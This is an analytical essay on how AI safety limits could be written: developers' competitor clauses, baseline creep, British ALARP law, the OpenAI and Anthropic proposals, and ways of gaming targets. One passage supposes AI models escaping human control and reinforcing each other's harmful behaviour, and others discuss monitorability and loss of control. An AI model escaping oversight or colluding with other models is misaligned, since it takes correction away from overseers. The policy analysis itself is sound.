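| Anthropic | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its required safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
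| OpenAI | Another developer releases a "High" or "Critical" model without comparable safeguards | May adjust its safeguards under several conditions |
| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker security | May adjust its recommended security levels |
| Meta | A catastrophe would happen even without this particular model | Model does not reach the "critical" threshold |
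| Microsoft | Tools and information already available, including open models | Considers the capability that the model adds |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Counts only "material" help beyond these |

Some of these clauses were recent. Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Anthropic broadened the clause in October 2024 and dropped it in February 2026, when it adopted the competitor commitments described above. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but kept the provision on security levels.

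OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above medium risk. OpenAI attached stricter conditions than the other companies did. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the framework to classify Astra and linked to the April 2025 update.

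The table contains two different mechanisms. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind allowed themselves to reduce safeguards for a model that had already reached a threshold. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon made the comparison part of the threshold, so a rival's release can stop a model from ever reaching it. Outsiders would find this harder to notice, because the company has no safeguard to withdraw and nothing to announce.

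Suppose two companies each release a model that could enable the same biological attack. On a literal reading of Meta's wording, neither model is critical, because the attack could still happen with the other one. Williams and colleagues say that it is unclear how Meta applies the test. They compare this reasoning to the case of a worker who breathes asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator can claim that its mine made no difference, but some courts would hold all of them liable. A developer that had recognised a risk and later weakened its safeguards would also struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

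### What a company must know before lowering a safeguard

Anthropic and OpenAI justified their clauses by arguing that safeguards achieve little if an equally capable model without them is already available. Williams and colleagues break this argument into three steps, and a company can go wrong at each.

The company must first establish that the rival's model has crossed the capability threshold. Companies have trouble doing this even for their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. For a rival's model, they may have to rely on published results, which can be incomplete, use different tests or exaggerate what the model can do. If the company overestimated the rival's model, it would have a false reason to relax.

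It must then show that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards. Companies keep some protections secret for commercial or security reasons, and conversations with a finished model won't reveal everything its developer did before release. Developers can also achieve the same protection with different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to have no rigorous way to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to judge a rival's reliably. The error here is in the opposite direction, since a company that underestimates its rival's protections will lower its own too far.

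The hardest step is to show that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. For deliberate misuse, this requires three assumptions about the attackers. The first is that they know the rival's dangerous model exists, but they may simply use the most famous model. The second is that they can easily switch to the rival's model, which is doubtful if it is an open model that they would have to run on their own computers. The third is that they gain nothing from using both models together, but two models with different strengths may be more useful to an attacker than either alone. Williams and colleagues rate the first two assumptions as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold.

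The reasoning is weaker still for accidents, which increase with the number of users, and for loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model raises the chance that at least one escapes to almost 2%. Escaped models might also exchange code or reinforce each other's harmful behaviour, which would raise the combined risk further.

A company that judged each of the three steps correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get all three right only about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). In practice the errors probably aren't independent, because competitive pressure biases them all towards concluding that the company can relax. Developers could reduce the errors by testing each other's models, which they have occasionally done. The frameworks don't yet explain how the companies would carry out any of the steps.

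### How small increases add up

Even accurate comparisons can let safety standards decline. Williams and colleagues describe how this could happen suddenly, when one irresponsible developer lowers the standard for everyone. Suppose five developers each have a risk of 1 unit and a sixth releases a model with a risk of 4, for a total of 9. If the other five relax their safeguards until they are just below the sixth, the total rises to nearly 24, although each of the five is still less dangerous than the sixth. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival would not prevent this, but its separate condition on the overall risk might, if the company applied it strictly.

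The slow version is the risk creep that the Frontier Model Forum warns about. Suppose that each release may be up to 5% riskier than the riskiest comparable model on the market, and that developers use the full allowance. After $n$ releases the risk of the newest model is

$$R_n = 1.05^n R_0$$

and it doubles when $n = \ln 2 / \ln 1.05 \approx 14.2$, so the fifteenth release is more than twice as risky as the original. The thirtieth is over four times as risky, and the forty-eighth more than ten times. The count runs across the whole industry. If six companies each release two such models a year, the risk doubles in about 15 months, and no company has ever added more than 5%. With an allowance of 1%, doubling takes about 70 releases, so a smaller allowance delays the problem without removing it.

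Real erosion would probably be slower, because not every release would use the full allowance and only releases that exceed the previous maximum move the baseline. If one in three did so, doubling would take about 45 releases. None of the six frameworks states a percentage. Anthropic's old clause referred to a "small" increase and OpenAI's to one that is not meaningful, so nobody can calculate how much these companies allowed.

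A rule that allows no increase in risk can also fail if companies overestimate the risk of their rivals' models. Suppose a company's new model must be no riskier than the riskiest comparable model, but the company overestimates that model's risk by 5%. It can then release a model that is 5% riskier while believing that it complies, and the next company can repeat the mistake. Some overestimation is likely even if the individual estimates are unbiased, because a company that picks the highest of several rough estimates will tend to pick one that is too high.

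### Freezing the baseline

The standard reply is to freeze the baseline at a date such as 2023, so that the fiftieth release faces the same ceiling as the first. Anthropic still does this in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that, with only the best AI models of 2023, would require one of a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic decides separately how much risk to accept.

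The Frontier Model Forum doubts that companies could sustain a frozen baseline without industry-wide or international standards, because a developer that keeps to one is at a disadvantage against rivals that don't. If the chatbot's developer had to return to a 2023 level of 5 while its rival stayed at 15, the developer might have to withdraw the product, and more than two-thirds of its users might move to the rival.

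The 2023 baseline also becomes harder to interpret as the world changes. If cheaper laboratory equipment raised every group's chance of a successful biological attack from 10 to 20 in a million, a model that gave no help would appear to have doubled the risk. The developer could correct for this by estimating what attackers could do with today's equipment and the AI of 2023. But that combination has never existed, and volunteers who have used newer models for years would make a poor control group.

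Freezing the baseline in effect turns a relative criterion into a fixed limit. This keeps the advantage in measurement but gives up the flexibility meant to stop the rule from going out of date, and it again requires a careful company to act alone. The Forum suggests a compromise in which developers promise safeguards at least as strict as the prevailing industry norm and share enough information, publicly or privately, for others to do the same. This would make it easier to judge a rival's safeguards, but the standard would still fall if enough companies relaxed theirs.

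## The case for a limit combined with a duty to improve

A fixed limit alone requires nothing more of a developer that meets it, while a duty to improve alone lets a developer keep selling a dangerous product as it improves. Some people therefore support combining the two. Developers would have to stay within a stated level of risk, whatever compliance costs, and keep reducing the risk below that level until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth. British regulators have supervised factories, railways and nuclear plants on roughly this basis for decades.

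### The meaning of "reasonably practicable"

The meaning of the duty to keep reducing risk comes from a mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Edwards, a miner, died when part of an underground road gave way. Mine owners had to keep such roads secure unless this was not "reasonably practicable", and the Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every road in every mine. The Court of Appeal held the Board liable because it only had to shore up the roads that needed it. Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and escapes the duty only if this sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The owner must make this comparison before any accident and must prove the disproportion in court.

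Parliament made this the general standard for workplaces in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Engineers describe a risk that meets it as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Act contains no figures, but the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, supplied them in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which divides risks into three bands by a person's yearly chance of death. HSE treats a chance above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances, whatever the benefits of the activity. The limit for the public is lower because other people impose the risk on them. Below 1 in a million, HSE calls the risk broadly acceptable and seldom asks for more. Between those levels the risk is "tolerable", but only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable.

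The duty has more legal weight than the limit. It is in the statute and covers all three bands, so an operator whose risk is below 1 in a million must still take a precaution that costs very little. The upper limit comes from HSE's guidance on how it applies the statute, so HSE can revise the limit without going back to Parliament.

### Gross disproportion in figures

Suppose a safety measure costs $C$ and averts $D$ deaths over the life of a plant, and the regulator values each death averted at $V$. The operator must take the measure if

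$$C \le k \times D \times V$$

where $k$ is the disproportion factor. An ordinary cost-benefit test would set $k$ at 1. Asquith's "gross" means that $k$ has to be higher, so that an operator in doubt spends the money. HSE has never fixed a value. Its guidance refers to evidence given at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, which suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For the public, it suggested 2 where the risk is low and 10 where it is high.

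A measure that averts 0.2 deaths, at £2 million each, brings a benefit of £400,000. The operator's duty then depends on the price:

| Cost of the measure | Cost divided by benefit | $k = 2$ | $k = 3$ | $k = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £200,000 | 0.5 | Must act | Must act | Must act |
| £1 million | 2.5 | May decline | Must act | Must act |
| £10 million | 25 | May decline | May decline | May decline |

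The factor changes the outcome only for the £1 million measure. An operator would not have to adopt it under an ordinary cost-benefit test, or under the factor for a low public risk, but would have to if the plant were close to the upper limit. If the plant were above the limit, the table would no longer apply. The operator would have to close the plant or reduce the risk, even if the only available measure cost £10 million.

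Inspectors seldom ask for this calculation. They expect operators to follow established good practice in their industry, and HSE reserves the calculation mainly for new or complicated hazards. Good practice is a relative criterion with a moving baseline, like the comparisons with competitors in AI developers' frameworks. But this baseline tends to become safer, because once one operator has shown that a measure is affordable, the others struggle to argue that it isn't.

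### What the duty would ask of an AI developer

The hypothetical chatbot gives 10 harmful answers per million conversations. Under a limit of 5, its developer would be in breach and could not use cost as a defence. At 4 per million, the developer would comply with the limit but would still have to adopt any filter or further training whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in harm.

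Unlike a year-on-year target, this duty binds a new developer from its first day and creates no ratchet effect, because it depends on which measures are available and what they cost rather than on last year's score. But the duty sets no rate or deadline for improvement. If nobody knows an affordable way to make the chatbot safer, its score may stay at 4 indefinitely.

Catastrophic risks are harder to fit into the formula. In the earlier biological example, a regulator allowed a model to add 1 in 10,000 a year to the probability of an attack that kills a thousand people. If a model uses the whole allowance and an extra safeguard would halve it, the safeguard averts

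$$0.00005 \times 1{,}000 = 0.05 \text{ deaths a year}$$

with a value of £100,000. Even at a factor of 10, the developer would not have to spend more than £1 million a year on it. That seems very little for a disaster of this size. A regulator who agreed with the Dutch nuclear rules, which treat one large accident as far worse than many small ones, would need a higher factor or a higher value per death for such events.

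Whether a model meets the limit also depends on the number of attackers, which is unknown. With 200 groups instead of 20, the same model would exceed the limit, and the developer would have to install the safeguard whatever it cost. But the combined rule reduces the harm from underestimating the risk, since a developer that wrongly believes it is under the limit must still take the cheap precautions.

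### OpenAI's proposal for limits that can rise

On 30 November 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proposals for ceilings on AI development and conditions for exceeding them. Both proposals base their ceilings on what a model can do, whereas HSE bases its bands on the chance of death.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, proposes two principles for standards that all developers would share. The first is a set of "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one that does what its makers intend, if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques increased and as people's own abilities grew. The second principle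 is that developers must demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman want the test for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or how well people can observe what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

The limits need a yardstick, and OpenAI's candidate is *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for it eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Researchers give the model a text that it has not seen in training and record the probability it assigns to each successive token, a word or piece of a word. The log-perplexity is

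$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where $x_i$ is the token that actually comes next and $N$ is the number of tokens. A lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, the typical probability that the model gave to the right token rose from 37% to 40%. Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, where the probability reaches one half. He says that he doesn't know what they will be.

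Pachocki therefore proposes that developers commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. If the first limit were 0.70, for example, a company with a model at 0.76 could continue, but it could not go below 0.70 until the milestone was met. Pachocki gives no figure for the limit. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as observing that he also does not specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it.

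Britain's HSE keeps the ceiling on risk fixed and makes operators push the risk below it, whereas OpenAI would raise a ceiling on capability as safeguards improve. If a new model can do twice as much damage but its safeguards fail half as often, the risk is the same as before, and the developer may proceed. OpenAI's two principles do not require the developer to reduce the risk. They combine a limit with a duty to improve safeguards, but the duty applies only to a developer that wants to exceed the current capability ceiling.

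### Whether perplexity can support a limit

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomes the publication of the figures but points out that perplexity measures only pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later phases of training and from teaching models to reason step by step, so a limit on perplexity alone would not have covered that progress.

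Pachocki had conceded this weakness himself, along with three others. Companies train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, so as models approach it, small improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger and larger leaps in ability. This last weakness is awkward for a regulator, since the measure would be least sensitive when models were most capable.

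OpenAI's answer is to use perplexity "alongside other evaluations", which it doesn't name. Mowshowitz still considers the measure useful, and complains that Anthropic prefers tests of specific capabilities but has not proposed a concrete alternative. The problem of comparing developers' scores may be the easiest to solve. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft reported, with OpenAI's permission, that one of his company's models scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data. The two companies' scores are directly comparable because their models split text into tokens the same way. For other developers, he suggests measuring the error per byte of text instead of per token.

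InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI took its published scores from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. An independent assessor would need its own secret test data, since a company that had the data could train on it.

### Amodei's five principles for legislation

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addresses legislators in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants the law to slow it down. He names five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Full recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI with no human taking part.

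Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes how each principle would work. Frontier companies would have to assess risks when they start training a new model, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and regulators could block any release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, an arrangement modeled on bank supervision.

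The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next one, except for safety work. Amodei compares it to the control rod of a nuclear reactor. If a company needs $d$ days to build a successor after a wait of $w$ days, it can produce at most

$$\frac{365}{d + w}$$

generations a year. Even if AI reduced the building time to almost nothing, a wait of 60 days would hold the company to about six generations a year, and 90 days to about four. The rule doesn't limit how much more capable each generation may be.

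Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks that this is too fast. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reprints his comment that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". His point is supported by the fact that a company that now produces two generations a year could triple its pace and still observe a 60-day wait. Amodei's proposal does let a qualified agency extend the period, so the objection is to the starting value. Anthropic has so far adopted only a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

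*Iron Makes Iron*, published in Hyperdimensional before either proposal, made the opposite complaint. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes Hyperdimensional in his own name, supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development. However, he fears that alarm about self-improvement will lead to rules against any use of AI to improve AI, a long-standing practice in the field. Amodei also distinguishes assistance from full automation, but his waiting period would apply to both, because it would bar a new model from capability research even under close human supervision. A supporter could answer that a delay of two or three months is a modest burden if outsiders can't tell where assistance ends and full automation begins.

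Amodei's last principle, pacing, comes closest to combining a limit with a duty to improve. Under it, authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that exceeded certain capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety and security. He prefers this to a cap on computing power and proposes no values for the thresholds. As in OpenAI's scheme, safeguards have to improve as capability grows, but a developer that stays below the next threshold doesn't have to reduce its risk further.

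Amodei does support something like the British duty elsewhere in his essay, when he discusses liability. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that companies should remain responsible for harm when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", and that compliance with AI legislation should not protect them. A developer below every threshold would therefore still have a reason to take affordable precautions. But a court normally considers whether a company took reasonable care only after somebody has been harmed and sued, whereas a British inspector can demand a precaution beforehand. Mowshowitz agrees with keeping liability but doubts that it gives companies a strong enough incentive by itself.

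### Who decides when a limit moves

The two proposals contain limits of several kinds, and differ most in whom they trust to change them.

| Proposal | Element | Kind of criterion | Who would move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ceiling on how far AI may exceed people | Relative to human ability; can rise | "Society", with no body named |
| OpenAI | Proof of safeguards before each capability threshold | Fixed at each step; proof allows the developer to pass | Left open |
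| OpenAI (Pachocki) | No crossing of a perplexity limit before a monitoring milestone | Fixed, without a value so far | Developers jointly, with no verifier named |
| Amodei | Risk assessments and embedded evaluators | None of the three; duties on management | No limit to move |
| Amodei | Power to block unacceptable risks | Fixed, if the regulator states a level | Regulator |
| Amodei | Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Fixed, but on time and not on risk | A qualified agency, which may extend it |
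| Amodei | Safeguards to match capability | Fixed thresholds; directional for safeguards | A qualified agency |

OpenAI proposes limits that can rise but doesn't say who would decide to raise them, which is a serious gap. If developers decide jointly, the companies that would profit from a higher limit also judge whether they have earned it. OpenAI had been more definite in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on capability. He also wanted governments to establish shared "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. The two texts are compatible, but only the earlier one gives the state a clear role.

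Amodei names an agency, and critics have asked whether it could do the job. Mowshowitz asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough. He expects that a company could satisfy the law with a report that revealed little, and he cites Anthropic's practice of maintaining one framework for California's Senate Bill 53 alongside its own policy. He calls embedded evaluators a partial answer but says companies have not given them the full access they promised. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, objects to the agency itself. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his argument that Amodei makes the regulator a single point of failure and that the large laboratories would end up writing its rules. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, which spares small firms the cost but doesn't address who would influence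 the regulator.

According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, raise the more basic objection that regulators can't approve models one at a time because nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. The process could then give companies a stamp of approval for continuing dangerously. If they are right, the same problem affects every limit that moves when safeguards are "sufficient", including OpenAI's. The British rule works in mines partly because engineers know how roofs fail and can say what another prop would achieve.

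A limit that never moves would avoid this problem. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Amodei responds to such proposals by arguing that authoritarian states must not build these systems first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely or how he would discover that he was wrong. He also thinks Amodei overstates the danger of China taking the lead.

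Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. He says the only federal bill the company has supported would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. He suggests that someone draft the law Amodei describes, so that Anthropic has to say publicly whether it supports it. Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities.

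## How little action can satisfy each kind of criterion

Critics of improvement targets say that a developer can meet them with almost no effort. This is true of many real targets, because they let the company choose the starting point, measure or deadline. Careful drafting can remove most of these choices. Fixed limits also have weaknesses. Companies and public bodies have met them by stopping just short of a breach or by performing well only during the test, and regulators sometimes change the limits.

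### Choosing the starting point and the measure

A developer that picks its own baseline year can pick one with an unusually high count of harmful answers. Suppose a chatbot's true rate is always 10 harmful answers per million conversations, and the developer reviews a million conversations a year. The yearly counts will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, and the highest of three counts will average about 12.7. A developer that uses the worst of the three years as its baseline can expect to report a fall of about 21% the following year without doing anything. Choosing a dangerous competitor as the comparison has the same effect under a relative criterion. The rule can prevent developers from picking a bad year by using the average of several years as the baseline. If those years all come before the regulator announces the rule, developers also have no reason to let standards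 slip while the baseline is being measured.

A choice of measures gives similar freedom. If a developer tracks five independent measures and none of them has really changed, each still has roughly an even chance of falling in a given year. The chance that at least one falls is

$$1 - 0.5^5 \approx 97\%$$

and the developer can report that one. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found this kind of freedom in a voluntary climate programme of the early 2000s. One industry group had promised to cut its emissions of a single gas by 10%, while another had promised to cut its emissions per unit of output by 12%. Nobody can tell from these figures which group promised more. The remedy is to name the measure, the test questions and the graders before the year begins, and to make the developer publish its other results as well.

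Some goals describe work instead of results. A developer that promises to run twenty safety exercises complies by running them, whatever they find, and some of Anthropic's published goals are of this type. Climate Leaders, another voluntary American programme, asked each company to set an emissions goal, usually within two years of joining. Setting a goal doesn't reduce emissions, yet GAO found that only 38 of the 74 companies had set one by November 2005. A stricter clause would state what the work should achieve and by when. For rare catastrophes, where nobody can observe the result, a goal about activity may be the best available, but the rule can still specify what the company must do when an exercise finds a problem.

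If a criterion requires improvement but states no minimum rate, a fall from 1,200 harmful answers to 1,199 is enough to meet it. A minimum rate prevents this if it has a deadline and interim checks and is larger than the yearly variation due to chance.

A developer can also reset the baseline. Suppose it reduces a chatbot's rate of harmful answers from 12 to 9, then replaces the chatbot with a new model that scores 14 and treats that model as a new product with its own baseline. It can comply again by cutting the new rate by 25%, to 10.5, even though the product is now worse than before. Changing the definition of a harmful answer also resets the baseline, but is harder to notice. The rule can apply each model's target to its successor, and can require the developer to score both models by the same method whenever the method changes. The developer would then have to keep a working copy of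 the old model.

### A falling rate and a rising total

Under an intensity measure, which counts harm per unit of use, total harm can grow as use grows. Suppose a developer must cut its chatbot's rate of harmful answers by 10% a year, starting from 10 per million conversations, and does exactly that. Use starts at 1 billion conversations a year and doubles annually, so harmful answers rise from 10,000 in the first year to 18,000 in the second.

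| Year | Harmful answers per million | Conversations (millions) | Total harmful answers | Total allowed by a limit of 5 per million | Rate that holds the total at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 2,000 | 18,000 | 10,000 | 5 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 4,000 | 32,400 | 20,000 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 7.29 | 8,000 | 58,320 | 40,000 | 1.25 |

The developer complies every year, and after three years the total is almost six times as high as at the start. If the rate falls by a fraction $r$ each year and use grows by a fraction $g$, the total is multiplied each year by

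$$(1-r)(1+g)$$

which is $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ here. The total stays constant only if $r = g/(1+g)$, so this developer would have to halve its rate every year.

A limit of 5 per million would fail the chatbot in all four years. But a chatbot that exactly met the limit would still give 40,000 harmful answers in the third year, four times the original chatbot's total in year 0. The limit is stricter than the 10% target in this example, but neither accounts for growth. A regulator concerned about the total has to limit it, or at least require the developer to publish it.

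A limit on one company's total can also push users to a more harmful rival. The 7,000 million extra conversations in year 3 would have produced 105,000 harmful answers on a rival chatbot with 15 per million, compared with about 51,000 on this one. For harms that users can carry from one product to another, a limit on the industry's total makes more sense, although the regulator must then divide it among companies.

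### The American climate target of 2002

In February 2002, having rejected the Kyoto Protocol, an international agreement to limit greenhouse gas emissions, President George W. Bush adopted an intensity target for the American economy. The target was to cut emissions per dollar of economic output by 18% in ten years. The White House (2002) put this at a fall from 183 to 151 tons per million dollars, and said it would first "slow the growth" of emissions and later, if the science justified it, reverse that growth.

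Glenn Hubbard, the chairman of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, defended the choice in *Realism in Cutting Emissions* (Hubbard, 2002), calling the target far more workable than an "arbitrary" goal for total emissions. The main advantage of an intensity target is that it adjusts to growth, so an unexpected boom doesn't force sudden cuts. C2ES, a climate policy organisation, accepted that this keeps the economic cost down but pointed out that such a target doesn't guarantee any particular level of environmental protection.

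This target also required little beyond what the government already expected. American emissions intensity had been falling for about 50 years, partly because nuclear power, hydropower and natural gas were replacing coal and oil. The Energy Information Administration's *Issues in Focus* forecast a further fall of nearly 14% by 2012. *Climate Change*, Stephenson's (2003) testimony to the Senate, set out what the plan would add.

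| | 2002 | 2012 without the plan | 2012 with the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tons per million dollars of output | 183 | 158 (down 14%) | 150 (down 18%) |
| Emissions, in million tons of carbon equivalent | 1,917 | 2,279 (up 19%) | 2,173 (up 13%) |

More than three-quarters of the promised improvement was therefore expected without the plan. The plan would reduce total emissions over the whole period by 2% compared with the forecast. These figures imply economic growth of about 38%, so intensity would have had to fall by about 28% just to keep emissions at their 2002 level.

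John Stephenson, a director at GAO, found no stated reason why the government had chosen four extra percentage points rather than two or six. The plan listed 30 measures but estimated savings for only 11, and the savings from eight of those were not clearly due to the plan. One of the eight was an agreement that semiconductor manufacturers had signed almost a year before the president announced the plan. The other three would save 8 million tons a year in total, compared with the 106 million that the plan needed in 2012. The government also intended to check its progress only in 2012, more than three years after Bush would have to leave office. Stephenson warned that without an interim check, nobody would know for a decade whether the plan was working.

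Emissions then departed from the forecast. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, they rose in most years until 2007, fell substantially in 2008 and 2009, and fell again in 2011 and 2012. Doyle's *Rich Nations' Greenhouse Gas Emissions Fall in 2012, Led by U.S* reported that by 2012 they were at their lowest in almost two decades, amid a shift from coal to natural gas. The United States would therefore also have met a cap fixed at the 2002 level, and could have done so without any climate policy. A fixed limit is no better than an improvement target at preventing credit for changes that would have happened anyway.

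An AI developer could claim the same kind of credit if its chatbot became safer because of general training improvements made for commercial reasons. To require additional effort, a regulator can ask for improvement beyond an independent forecast published in advance. Companies would then have an incentive to argue for a pessimistic forecast, and as the American case shows, even an honest forecast can be badly wrong.

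### The ratchet effect

A target that starts each year from the previous year's result can discourage improvement. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models this problem for an enterprise whose planners use its current performance to set its future targets. The enterprise must weigh the reward for doing well now against the harder targets that will follow.

Suppose a developer's model gives 12 harmful answers per million, and the developer must cut that rate by 25% a year for two years, with each cut measured from the previous year's result. It has found changes that would lower the rate to 6 immediately, but it doesn't expect to get below 6 within the two years.

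| | Year 1 target | Year 1 result | Year 2 target | Year 2 result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes all the changes at once | 9 | 6 | 4.5 | 6 | Fails in year 2 |
| Holds some back | 9 | 9 | 6.75 | 6 | Passes both years |

To comply, the developer must leave its users with three avoidable harmful answers per million conversations in the first year. If the regulator instead calculates both targets from the original rate of 12, the targets are 9 and 6.75, and the developer can cut its rate to 6 immediately without penalty.

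The calculation is similar when a company earns a reward for beating its target. Let $b$ be the reward for each point, $\lambda$ the amount by which each point tightens next year's target, and $\delta$ the value today of a dollar received next year. For a company that expects a given result next year, an extra point this year is worth

$$b(1 - \delta\lambda)$$

If the whole improvement carries over into the next target ($\lambda = 1$) and $\delta$ is 0.95, the company keeps only 5% of the incentive it would have without the ratchet.

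Some of the best field evidence on ratcheting, where good performance raises the next target, comes from CCU, Chile's largest drinks company. Its salespeople earn much of their pay by meeting monthly goals. In about half of its sales units, supervisors used to set these goals, and some raised them much more than others after a good month. In August 2016 CCU moved all these units to a single formula, which reduced the ratchet for some salespeople and increased it for others. Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, compared sales before and after the change. Salespeople sold 19% more on average for each standard deviation drop in the ratcheting they faced. The response was strongest between no ratchet and a slight one, so a regulator that softens a ratchet without removing it may gain little.

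CCU's formula still contains a ratchet. It weights last month's sales at 25%, the two months before at 15% and 10%, and the same month of the previous year at 50%. The weights add up to 100%, so each extra crate a salesperson sells raises later goals by one crate in total. Bojilov and colleagues found that daily sales slowed as salespeople approached the month's goal and were 27% lower once they had passed it by more than a fifth.

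Other research casts doubt on how general the effect is. *The Ratchet Effect* used nine annual surveys, from 2011 to 2019, and confirmed that companies raise targets after good results. But managers who had done well found their next target easier, which contradicts the theory. In the experiments in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), a substantial ratchet effect almost disappeared when employers and workers faced competition. CCU, the main drinks producer in Chile, has little competition for its salespeople. An AI developer is in a similar position to those salespeople because it normally can't choose another regulator, although customers who want a safer product may still give it a reason to improve.

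Regulators could also weaken the ratchet by setting each company's target from the results of similar companies, so that its own success would have little effect on its next target. IESE Business School describes a study of 376 branches of a travel company, in which comparison with similar branches helped managers judge whether a good year reflected a lasting change. But there are few leading AI developers, and if they all improved more slowly together, their targets would also tighten more slowly.

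### Cheap ways to meet a fixed limit

An improvement target with a fixed baseline, rate, deadline and measure is in effect a series of fixed limits. It avoids the ratchet effect, but companies can meet it with little action, in the same ways they can meet any other limit.

The simplest way to meet a fixed limit with little action is to stay just below it. If the limit is 5 harmful answers per million, a developer whose chatbot gives 3 can save money by removing a filter and letting the rate rise to 4.9. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this a threshold effect. A limit puts pressure on those who miss it but lets those who do better get worse until they approach it. A no-deterioration duty would prevent this, as would the British duty to take reasonably practicable precautions if the filter was affordable.

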